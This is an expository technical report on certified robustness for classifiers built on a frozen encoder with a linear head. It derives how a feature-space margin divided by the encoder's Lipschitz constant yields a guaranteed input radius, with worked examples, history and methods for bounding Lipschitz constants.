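# Certified robustness from feature-space margins: how a linear classifier's margin on encoder features becomes a guaranteed input radius

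## What does it mean to certify a classifier built on a fixed encoder?

Research on certified robustness aims to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's prediction. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as labeling a photograph "cat" or "truck". The need for proofs arose when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a carefully computed change, too faint to see, could alter a neural network's prediction. The paper named the altered inputs adversarial examples, and the change itself is called an adversarial perturbation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that moving each input value by 0.007 could change the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet. On that network's scale, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit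 image can record.

Many classifiers have two parts, an encoder and a linear head. The encoder, written φ, turns an input x into a feature vector φ(x), typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The linear head gives each class j the score w_j·φ(x) + b_j, where w_j is a vector of weights and b_j is a constant, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Training on a new task sets the head's weights and constants and leaves the encoder unchanged.

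Practitioners call this linear probing, and it works well enough to be routine. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a large image encoder without labels and then fitted linear heads to its frozen features. The heads reached 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and averaged 93.0% over twelve datasets. Training a head also takes little compute, because the encoder does not have to run again. *CanViT* (2026) fitted its heads to stored feature vectors without reloading the images. A head can also be fitted without neural-network training. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes one fitted as a linear support vector machine, an older method that maximizes the separation between classes.

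Sometimes the person training the head does not have a copy of the encoder. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) describes "encoder as a service", in which a company such as OpenAI or Clarifai runs the encoder, and customers send inputs and get feature vectors back.

Models that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked widely used image encoders without targeting a particular task, and the same attack disrupted classification, captioning, image retrieval and depth estimation. A robust head cannot fix an encoder's weaknesses. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* that a linear head can resist a perturbation only if the perturbed input's features stay on the right side of the head's boundary,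 and the encoder determines those features. A certificate for the whole classifier therefore has to cover both the encoder and the head.

### Distance, margin and radius

Any claim about small changes needs a measure of size. The ℓ2 distance between two inputs is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any coordinate. A change of (0.3, 0.4) has ℓ2 size 0.5 and ℓ∞ size 0.4.

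The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances differ much more for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 1/255, one step on the 8-bit scale, moves the image by about 0.004 in ℓ∞ and about 0.22 in ℓ2. Changing just one number by 0.22 moves the image by the same amount in ℓ2. The ball of radius r around x contains all inputs within distance r of x, so the choice of distance determines which changes to x stay inside the ball.

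The pairwise margin between the winning class and a rival is the difference between their scores. If "cat" scores 4.0, "dog" 2.5 and "truck" 1.0, the pairwise margins are 1.5 and 3.0. The margin at an input is its smallest pairwise margin, which is 1.5 here.

A certified radius at an input x is a distance R for which we can prove that every input closer to x than R gets the same prediction as x. The radius can differ from one input to another. If 0.25 is a certified radius at a photograph, so is 0.1. The largest possible certified radius is the distance from the photograph to the decision boundary, where the top-scoring class ties with another.

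Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 620 of those have certified radii of 0.25 or more. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its certified accuracy at 0.25 is 62%. The other 280 correctly classified images may also be robust at that radius, but the method does not establish this, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust.

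### Lipschitz constants

The proofs need a limit on how fast a function's output can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change. For f(t) = 3t + 1 the constant is 3. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the general definition, in which input and output may use different distances; unless a passage names another, the distance is ℓ2 on both sides.

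A global Lipschitz constant applies to all pairs of inputs, while a local one applies only to pairs within a stated region. For example, suppose a function equals 0 up to t = 1, rises linearly to 1 between t = 1 and t = 1.02, and stays there. Its global constant is 50 because of the short steep stretch, but its local constant on the interval from −1 to 1 is 0. Starting from t = 0, the global constant guarantees that the output stays below 0.5 only for a distance of 0.01, although it actually stays below 0.5 for a distance of 1.01.

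In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) argue that good classifiers are much like this function, nearly flat over large regions with sharp transitions between classes, and that a global constant mainly reflects the transitions. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

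For a matrix the distinction disappears, because if f(x) = Wx + b, then f(x) − f(x′) = W(x − x′). The constant b drops out, and the ratio depends only on the direction of the change. The Lipschitz constant is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector, which is its largest singular value, or spectral norm. This can be larger than every entry of W. For example, the two-by-two matrix filled with ones has spectral norm 2, and it doubles the length of (1, 1) by sending it to (2, 2).

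### The exact radius of a linear classifier

Suppose there is no encoder and a linear classifier acts directly on x. Let c be the winning class. Its pairwise margin over class j is

m_j(x) = (w_c − w_j)·x + b_c − b_j.

Adding a perturbation δ changes this by (w_c − w_j)·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that quantity is at most ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ in size. Class j therefore cannot catch up while δ is shorter than m_j(x) / ‖w_c − w_j‖₂. A perturbation pointing exactly against w_c − w_j uses up the whole allowance, and at that length the two scores tie. The limit is thus the true distance to the tie between c and j, and the radius of the classifier is the smallest such distance over all rivals:

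R(x) = min over j ≠ c of m_j(x) / ‖w_c − w_j‖₂.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the same formula geometrically. The inputs at which two classes tie form a flat surface (a line in two dimensions), and the shortest path to that surface is perpendicular to it. For ℓ∞ perturbations, only the denominator changes, to the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_c − w_j.

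Suppose a classifier has two input coordinates and three classes. Class A has weights (2, 3) and constant 0, class B has weights (−1, −1) and constant 5, and class C has weights (−10, −2) and constant 28. At x = (3, 1) the scores are 9, 1 and −4, so the classifier predicts A.

| Rival | Pairwise margin | Weight difference and its ℓ2 length | ℓ2 distance to the tie | ℓ∞ distance to the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
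| B | 8 | (3, 4), length 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 |
| C | 13 | (12, 5), length 13 | 13/13 = 1.0 | 13/17 ≈ 0.76 |

The exact ℓ2 radius is 1.0. At the nearest tie, roughly (2.08, 0.62), A and C both score 6. C limits the radius even though it came last, because its score starts further behind than B's but gains on A's faster. The margin of 8 is the gap between A and B, so going by the margin alone, we would have picked B as the closest rival, which is wrong.

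An exact radius can still be small. Goodfellow and colleagues use the ℓ∞ formula to show that small changes to every coordinate add up. With 3,072 coordinates and weight differences averaging 0.05 in size, a shift of 1/255 per coordinate can reduce a pairwise margin by 0.6. Their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25.

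### What changes when an encoder stands in front

A linear encoder φ(x) = Wx doesn't complicate certification, because the encoder and the head combine into one linear classifier. For two classes, *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the exact radius as the margin divided by the length of Wᵀu, where u is the head's weight vector.

Practical encoders are not linear. The boundary between two classes is still flat in feature space, but the inputs that φ maps to it can form a curved, folded surface, and no formula gives the distance to that surface. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the problem of finding its nearest point as typically non-convex and intractable. The DeepFool algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximates the classifier as linear near the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats.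 It usually ends at a close point across the true boundary, but not necessarily the closest. The distance can be computed exactly in principle, but deciding whether a ball contains a counterexample is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the known exact methods can become impractically slow on networks of useful size.

A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness by itself either. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin of ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, around one CIFAR-10 picture. The margin is 10.2 at the picture but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, a third of the length of the one-step shift computed earlier. A second network, built with its Lipschitz constant fixed at 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same picture.

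The classifier is still linear in feature space, so the formula above, with φ(x) in place of x, gives the exact distance the feature vector can move in any direction before the prediction changes. This distance is the feature-space radius, R_F. To turn it into a guarantee about inputs, we also need to bound the feature shift, which is the largest distance φ(x) moves when x changes by at most a given amount. A proved upper limit on the feature shift is called a stability bound. A Lipschitz constant L for the encoder gives one directly. For example, if L = 2, an input change of 0.1 moves the features by at most 0.2. The prediction cannot change as long as the stability bound is below R_F.

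### Surviving attacks and proving robustness

Most published robustness figures come from attacks, which search for a perturbation that changes the prediction. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from the input to the decision boundary, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.3 and a certificate gives a radius of 0.1, the distance is between 0.1 and 0.3. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded.

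Better searches for attacks have repeatedly broken uncertified defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on disrupting the gradients that guide an attacker's search, which attackers can get around. Researchers responded by testing new defences against attacks adapted to them, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed how to circumvent thirteen defences whose designers had attempted such tests.

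A classifier built on a fixed encoder can seem more robust than it is if the attack used to test it is weak. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) froze a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, and trained only a head on its features. With a linear head, accuracy was 61.9% on unaltered images and 46.3% under a standard ten-step attack, even though the encoder had no robustness training. But the method adds random noise at each prediction, which can mislead an attacker's search. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) retested a version with a more elaborate head and a reported robust accuracy of 46.0%. Their attack, which averages over the noise, reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 17.3%, so more than half of its apparent robustness was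 due to the weakness of the first attack.

A certificate is not subject to this kind of revision because it covers every perturbation in the ball, including those no one has thought to search for. Some methods give this guarantee with certainty, while randomized smoothing, which relies on random samples, gives it with a small error probability that the user chooses. Neither kind of guarantee extends outside the ball. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values, and the shifted image will often fall outside any ℓ2 ball that current methods can certify.

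Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact radius, though it may be tiny. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no existing defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

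### Stability and correctness

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently classifies a cat as a dog, a certificate can guarantee that it will make the same mistake throughout the ball. In the extreme case, a classifier that outputs "cat" for every input has an unlimited certified radius everywhere, but on a test set with ten equally common classes its certified accuracy is only 10% at any radius.

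Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only correct predictions, which requires labeled test inputs. When the classifier is in use, inputs have no labels, so the user receives a prediction and a radius with no proof that the prediction is correct. Too much stability can also be a fault. Hein and Andriushchenko trained some classifiers for which the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction was so large that the altered image belonged to the other class. A certified radius large enough to include that image would have guaranteed a wrong prediction on it.

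## How does a margin in feature space become a radius in input space?

The head determines how far the feature vector can move before the prediction changes, and the encoder determines how far a given input change can move it. Comparing these two distances gives a certificate.

### The derivation

The head is linear in the features, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for a linear classifier applies with φ(x) in place of x. With c as the winning class and m_j(x) as its pairwise margin over a rival j, the exact feature-space radius is

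R_F(x) = min over j ≠ c of m_j(x) / ‖w_c − w_j‖₂.

A rival class with the same weights as c has a constant pairwise margin, so its score can never reach c's, and we leave it out of the minimum.

Let S(r) be the largest shift in the encoder's features that an input change of size r or less can cause. If S(r) < R_F(x), no such change can move the features far enough to alter the prediction, so r is a certified radius. Nern and colleagues prove the result in this form. It holds for any encoder, even a discontinuous one, and for any distance on the inputs. We rarely know S(r) exactly, but we can use a stability bound instead.

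A global Lipschitz constant L supplies the simplest stability bound, S(r) ≤ L·r. This is below R_F whenever r is below R_F/L, which gives the basic conversion formula:

certified radius = R_F(x) / L.

We can also use the formula to find the R_F the head needs for a target radius. With L = 4, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires an R_F above 2. If we know only an upper bound on L, using it in the formula gives a smaller radius that is still valid, but an underestimate of L can produce a false certificate.

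Often a smaller constant holds near x but not everywhere. Suppose L is valid only for inputs within distance ρ of x. The argument then works only for changes that stay inside that region, and the certified radius is

min{ρ, R_F(x) / L}.

Leaving out ρ can give a wrong radius. Suppose an encoder's only feature is the earlier function that equals 0 up to t = 1 and rises to 1 by t = 1.02. The input starts at t = 0, and the head changes its prediction when the feature reaches 0.5, so R_F = 0.5. Within distance 1 the local constant L is 0, so R_F/L is infinite, yet the prediction changes at t = 1.01. The formula with ρ gives a radius of 1, which is correct and nearly the largest possible.

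A small ρ limits the radius directly, while a large ρ may bring steep stretches into the region and raise L. In this example, extending the region even slightly past t = 1 raises L from 0 to 50. Every choice of ρ gives a valid certificate, so we can try several and keep the largest radius.

The comparison with R_F also works for encoders, such as those based on sparse coding, whose stability bounds do not come from a global Lipschitz constant.

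### A worked example

Suppose an encoder has Lipschitz constant L = 4 and maps an input x to the features φ(x) = (3, 1). The linear head has no bias terms and three classes, A, B and C, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their scores are 3, 1 and −3, so the classifier predicts A.

The pairwise margin over B is 2, and the weight difference (1, −1) has length √2, so the distance to a tie with B is 2/√2 ≈ 1.414. The margin over C is 6, and the weight difference (2, 0) has length 2, so the distance to a tie with C is 3. R_F is the smaller of these distances, 1.414, so the certified radius is 1.414/4 ≈ 0.354. We can check R_F in the feature plane, where A and B tie wherever the two features are equal. The nearest such point to (3, 1) is (2, 2), which is √2 away.

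Two common shortcuts give a smaller radius. One divides the margin by the largest weight difference instead of treating each rival class separately. The other treats the encoder and head as a single network and divides the margin by √2 times a Lipschitz constant for that network. Here the constant is L·‖W‖, where W is the matrix whose rows are the class weights. In this example ‖W‖ = √2, because W maps (1, 0) to (1, 0, −1).

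| Method | Calculation | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise division | min(2/√2, 6/2) / 4 | 0.354 |
| Margin over largest weight difference | (2/2) / 4 | 0.25 |
| Whole-network formula | 2 / (√2 · 4 · √2) | 0.25 |

All three radii are valid, but the two shortcuts give radii almost 30% smaller than the pairwise one. Dividing by the largest weight difference combines B's small margin with C's large weight difference, as if one rival had both. Pairwise division takes hardly any more computation, because the lengths of the weight differences depend only on the head and we can compute them once. For 1,000 classes, there are 499,500 lengths. Each certificate then takes one run of the encoder and one division per rival.

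### Where the √2 comes from

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove the whole-network formula in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Suppose the vector of all class scores has Lipschitz constant L_F, so that an input change of size r moves it by at most L_F·r. The margin shrinks most when all of this movement goes into lowering the winning score by some amount a and raising one rival's score by some amount b. Since a² + b² can be at most (L_F·r)², the total reduction a + b is largest when a and b are equal, where it is √2·L_F·r. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by √2·L_F.

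The factor depends on what the Lipschitz constant L_F limits. If it limits each score separately, the top score could fall by L_F·r while a rival score rises by the same amount, so the factor is 2. If it limits the difference between two scores, the factor is 1. If it limits the whole score vector, the factor is √2, and using 1 instead would overstate the radius by 41%.

Pairwise division always gives a radius at least as large as the whole-network formula with L_F = L·‖W‖, because the difference between two class weight vectors has length at most √2·‖W‖. The two radii are equal when the class weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, since every difference then has length √2.

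The two radii can also differ widely. Adding (10, 0) to all three class weights in the example makes them (11, 0), (10, 1) and (9, 0). For any input, every score changes by the same amount, so the prediction stays the same and pairwise division still gives a radius of 0.354. But ‖W‖ grows to about 17.4, and the whole-network radius drops to 0.02. The whole-network formula is more useful when a direct bound on L_F is well below L·‖W‖. A user who trains a new head on a fixed encoder usually starts with a bound on L, so pairwise division is the better choice.

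### Rescaling and preprocessing

A margin or an R_F reported on its own doesn't measure robustness, because rescaling can increase either one without changing the certified radius. If we multiply the head's weights and constants by 10, every margin grows tenfold, but so does every weight difference, and R_F stays the same. If we multiply the features by 10 and divide the weights by 10, the scores stay the same, but R_F and L both grow tenfold. In the example, R_F becomes 14.14 and L becomes 40, so the radius is still 0.354.

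Scaling each feature by a different factor can change the certified radius, because L depends on the encoder's most sensitive direction even if the head ignores it. Suppose the encoder is φ(x) = (10x₁, 0.1x₂) and a two-class head has weight difference (0, 1) and a margin of 1. Then L = 10 and the certified radius is 0.1. Shrinking the unused first feature by a factor of 100 leaves the classifier unchanged but lowers L to 0.1 and raises the certified radius to 10, which is the true distance to the boundary.

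Preprocessing also affects the radius. Image pipelines commonly subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't change distances, but dividing by 0.25 multiplies them by 4, so an encoder with L = 1 on standardized pixels has L = 4 on the original ones. If we ignored this in the worked example, we would report a radius of 1.414 when we had proved only 0.354.

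When one function feeds into another, the product of their Lipschitz constants is a valid bound for the combination. If preprocessing divides the three color channels by different numbers, the smallest divisor determines its constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues apply the same calculation to batch normalization, which rescales each feature by a factor learned in training, so its constant is the largest of those factors. They point out that earlier training methods limited the weight matrices but not these layers, which could then undo that limit.

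Resizing an image can also stretch distances. Nern and colleagues enlarged 32 × 32 photographs to 256 × 256 for one of their encoders. If enlarging copies each pixel into an 8 × 8 block, a change to one pixel becomes 64 equal changes, and its ℓ2 size grows by a factor of √64 = 8. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant measured from the original photograph is then up to eight times the constant measured from the enlarged one. Nern and colleagues cited these blocks to explain why they attacked that encoder with perturbations of 1/255 instead of the 8/255 they used elsewhere.

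Rounding is worse because it has no Lipschitz constant. A tiny change can push a value over a rounding threshold and change the output by a full step. If the pipeline rounds pixel values, we can treat the rounded image as the input and certify a radius around it.

### Other distances

The derivation used ℓ2 distance for the features, but other distances work if we replace the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with Hölder's inequality,

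|u·v| ≤ ‖u‖_q · ‖v‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

To measure feature movement in ℓp, we divide each pairwise margin by the q-norm of the weight difference, where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. In the worked example, R_F is 2 in ℓ1, 1.414 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. The nearest tie is at (2, 2) in all three cases, and only the length of the move from (3, 1) changes with the norm.

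Distance can be measured differently in input space and feature space, as long as R_F and L use the same feature distance. For a certificate in ℓ∞, for example, L could be the largest ratio of ℓ2 feature movement to ℓ∞ input change.

The √2 in the whole-network formula also changes with the norm. Brau and colleagues give the factor as 2^(1/q) when inputs and scores are both measured in ℓp. It is 2 for ℓ∞, because the winning and rival scores can each change by the full amount, and 1 for ℓ1, because the two changes share a fixed total.

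An ℓ2 certificate also gives a guarantee in ℓ∞. If each of d coordinates changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is at most ε·√d, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only about 0.009 in ℓ∞, or 2.3/255. To guarantee 8/255, a common perturbation size in tests on these images, we would need an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. For the same ℓ2 radius, the ℓ∞ guarantee is smaller for larger images. On a 224 × 224 color photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees about a third of one 8-bit step.

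Tsuzuku and colleagues encountered this loss when they compared their results with an earlier method designed for ℓ∞. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, their median certified ℓ2 radius was 1.02, which was larger than the earlier method's guarantee in ℓ2. That radius converts to 0.036 in ℓ∞, while the earlier method had certified 0.1 for more than 94% of examples.

Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 also weakens the guarantee. An ℓ∞ radius of ε guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only ε, because an ℓ2 change of that size could fall entirely on one coordinate. Converting the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to ℓ∞ and back would leave an ℓ2 radius of only 0.009. It is better to bound L directly for the distance we care about.

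### How the formula developed

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* already contained part of the argument in 2013. It bounded a network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying bounds for the layers, and noted that small enough bounds would rule out adversarial examples. But the calculation did not include a margin, so it could not determine how small the bounds had to be. The paper also tested a linear car detector trained on the last-layer features of a fixed encoder, a large network that had learned from YouTube images without labels. Slight perturbations made the detector miss cars.

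Two papers connected the margin at the output to the margin in input space. An, Boussaid and Bennamoun (2015), in *How Can Deep Rectifier Networks Achieve Linear Separability and Preserve Distances?*, studied hidden layers that nearly preserve distances, so that the two margins are closely related. An, Hayat and colleagues (2015), in *Contractive Rectifier Networks for Nonlinear Maximum Margin Classification*, required hidden layers that never increase distances, which makes the margin in input space at least as large as the margin at the output layer. Their "margin" is a distance, as is usual for support vector machines, so this is the conversion formula for L ≤ 1. They aimed to find the boundary that best separates the classes.

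A version for general networks came from research on why networks perform well on data they were not trained on. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) bounds the distance from a training example to the decision boundary. The bound is a score based on the margin, divided by the largest spectral norm of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the outputs respond to small input changes.

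The printed theorem multiplies the margin by √2 where it should divide. We can check this with a network that outputs its input. At (3, 1) the margin is 2, the Jacobian has spectral norm 1, and the true distance to the boundary is 1.414, but the printed formula gives 2.83. The corrected result agrees with the whole-network formula of Tsuzuku and colleagues.

Sokolić and colleagues also stated a local version, but it was circular because finding the distance to the boundary required knowing the largest Jacobian norm within that same distance. Hein and Andriushchenko avoided this in 2017 by first fixing a region and then limiting the radius to the region's size, which is ρ in the formula above. Their theorem also treats each rival class separately and covers every ℓp distance.

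Their theorem bounds the slope of each score difference, f_c − f_j, directly as a function of the input, without separating the encoder from the head. With a linear head, that slope is at most the encoder's local Lipschitz constant times ‖w_c − w_j‖₂, and it can be much less if the encoder's features change most in directions that don't affect the score difference. Bounding the encoder and head separately can therefore give a smaller radius, but the encoder bound can be reused for every head trained on it, while bounds on score differences have to be recomputed for each head.

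In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues stated the conversion, R_F/L in this report's notation, for a network split just before its last layer. They said it follows directly from the definition of a Lipschitz constant and used it to compute the certificates in their experiments. Their main contribution was a training method that makes those certificates larger. It adds √2·c·L_F to the score of every incorrect class during training, where c is the desired radius, so the correct class must outscore the others by enough to certify that radius. On handwritten digits, the median certified radius was 0.012 with ordinary training and 1.02 with their method. Because the method changes every layer, someone who can train only the head cannot get this improvement.

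### Nonlinear heads

The theorem of Nern and colleagues does not cover nonlinear heads. The last two steps of the derivation still work for such heads, because those steps only compare R_F with the encoder's movement. But R_F is harder to find, since the boundaries between classes may be curved in feature space.

If the head is Lipschitz, so that the score difference between c and j changes by at most K_j per unit of feature movement, then the feature-space radius is at least the smallest value of m_j(x) / K_j over all classes j ≠ c. For a linear head, K_j = ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ and the bound is exact.

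Many nonlinear heads are small neural networks that end in a linear layer. We can count everything before that last layer as part of the encoder, which makes R_F exact again but increases L. If the head has one hidden layer with weight matrix V and ReLU units, L is multiplied by the spectral norm ‖V‖, because ReLU never increases distances. For example, if ‖V‖ = 3, L increases from 4 to 12. Retraining the head changes V, so we would have to recompute ‖V‖ each time.

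A convex head allows a different approach. Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, describes a two-class design in which the head g outputs one number, and a positive value means the "sensitive" class. A convex function never drops below any of its tangent planes. If z = φ(x) is the current feature vector and z′ is any other, then

g(z′) ≥ g(z) + ∇g(z)·(z′ − z),

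where ∇g(z) is the gradient of g at z. The right-hand side stays positive while z′ is closer to z than g(z) / ‖∇g(z)‖₂. Dividing by L gives the certified radius

g(φ(x)) / (L · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖₂).

For other ℓp distances, the dual norm of the gradient replaces the ℓ2 norm. The formula uses the head's slope only at the current features, so it works even when the slope has no upper limit elsewhere. For example, with a single feature z, the function g(z) = z² − 1 has no global Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit. At z = 3 its value is 8 and its slope is 6, so the feature-space radius is at least 8/6 ≈ 1.33. The nearest boundary point is z = 1, so the true distance is 2.

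The certificate works only for the sensitive class. When g is negative, we would need an upper bound on g, but a tangent plane gives only a lower bound. To certify both classes this way, g and −g would both have to be convex, which is true only of affine functions. For an affine g, the tangent plane is g itself, and the formula reduces to the exact radius of a two-class linear head.

Pfrommer argues that one-sided protection is enough for many real applications. A spammer wants the filter to accept spam as ordinary mail and has no reason to make ordinary mail look like spam. The same is true of malware and financial fraud. The head in this design is an input-convex neural network, which combines ReLU units with nonnegative weights to keep the output convex. Alone, this network can only separate a convex region from everything outside it, so the design puts a simple Lipschitz encoder in front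 to allow more complicated boundaries.

Computing a certificate takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, or a few milliseconds according to Pfrommer. Randomized smoothing and interval methods, which track ranges of possible values through the layers, typically took several seconds even for small networks. The certified radii were competitive with those of other methods in ℓ1 and comparable in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Requiring convexity may make a classifier harder to train. In a test on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, a convex network without an encoder reached only 73.4% accuracy on its own training images, although Pfrommer and colleagues had proved that some convex classifier fits them perfectly.

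## How can an encoder's Lipschitz constant be known?

A global Lipschitz constant that can support a proof can be obtained by computing an upper bound for a trained encoder, or by building a 1-Lipschitz encoder, which never increases distances, so its constant is at most 1 before training starts. Upper bounds on ordinary trained encoders are usually too large to be useful. 1-Lipschitz encoders have certified much more, but they need special layers and training, and the attention layers in most large encoders do not fit the approach.

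### Multiplying the layers' norms

Most encoders alternate linear layers with nonlinear functions such as ReLU. Since ReLU's Lipschitz constant is 1, the product of the linear layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on L for the whole encoder. Convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, are also linear, so they have spectral norms.

The product grows exponentially with depth. Suppose every layer has spectral norm 2 and the head has the feature-space radius of 1.414 from the worked example.

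| Layers | Bound on L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0014 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0000013 |

With ten layers, the certificate no longer covers a one-step change to a single pixel (size 0.004). Bounds of this size are common. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a small CIFAR-10 network in the usual way and got a bound of 7,618.8. A second network, trained with limits on its weight matrices, reached the same accuracy of about 45% with a bound of 15.2, and its accuracy fell more slowly under attack.

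The true constant can be far below the product of the layers' spectral norms, because the product is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the earlier layers stretched most. Suppose the first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 2. Each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4. Together, the layers multiply each coordinate by 0.2, so the true constant is 0.2.

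Nonlinear units are another source of slack. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with two hidden units. Its two weight matrices each have spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because only one unit is active at a time.

Residual blocks, which add their input to their output, make the bound looser still. If a block computes x + g(x) and g has constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. With K = 1, every block doubles the bound. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that this bound is exact only if the two terms point the same way at the worst input, which is unlikely in high dimensions. Their network, LiResNet, uses a linear g, so the whole block is one linear map whose norm can be computed directly. For g(x) = −x/2, the usual bound is 1.5, while the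 direct calculation gives 0.5.

The standard way to compute a spectral norm is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the vector grows. Brau and colleagues warn that this approaches the norm from below, so stopping early underestimates L and inflates the radius. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so it is safe to stop at any point. Brau and colleagues also describe a study that found exploitable flaws in the code of one certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificate allowed.

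### Tighter bounds on a trained encoder

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, but some upper bounds are tighter than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The best known, LipSDP (2019), uses semidefinite programming, a type of optimization that requires a matrix built from the unknowns to have a quadratic form that never changes sign. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) gives the version for one hidden layer, h(x) = W₁·ReLU(W₀x).

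Suppose two inputs differ by Δx. The values entering the ReLU units then differ by Δa = W₀Δx, and the values leaving them differ by some Δu. Because ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, each Δuᵢ lies between 0 and Δaᵢ, which means that Δuᵢ(Δaᵢ − Δuᵢ) is never negative. LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ, along with a nonnegative weight tᵢ for each unit, such that

‖W₁Δu‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δuᵢ(Δaᵢ − Δuᵢ) ≤ 0

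for every Δx and Δu. Since the sum is nonnegative for any change the network can produce, ‖W₁Δu‖² is at most ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

For the |x| network, we can set both weights and ρ to 1. The left-hand side then simplifies to −(Δu₁ − Δu₂ − Δx)², which is never positive, so the bound is 1. This is the true constant and half the product bound.

Solving the program takes a lot of computation because its matrix has a row for every input coordinate and every hidden unit. A single layer of 1,000 units on CIFAR-10 images needs 4,072 rows. Fazlyab and colleagues say that even versions that exploit the layered structure of networks do not scale to large models.

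Their own method, LipLT, is less accurate but much cheaper. It separates the linear part of each nonlinear function from the rest. ReLU(z), for example, is z/2 + |z|/2. The linear halves of the layers combine into one matrix, in which mismatched directions can cancel, and only the remainder needs the product. For one hidden layer the bound is

½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖·‖W₀‖,

which is never larger than the product. The methods compare as follows on the two small examples, with a ReLU between the two layers of the first.

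| Bound | Mismatched layers | \|x\| network |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 4 | 2 |
| LipLT | 2.1 | 1 |
| LipSDP | 0.2 | 1 |
| True constant | 0.2 | 1 |

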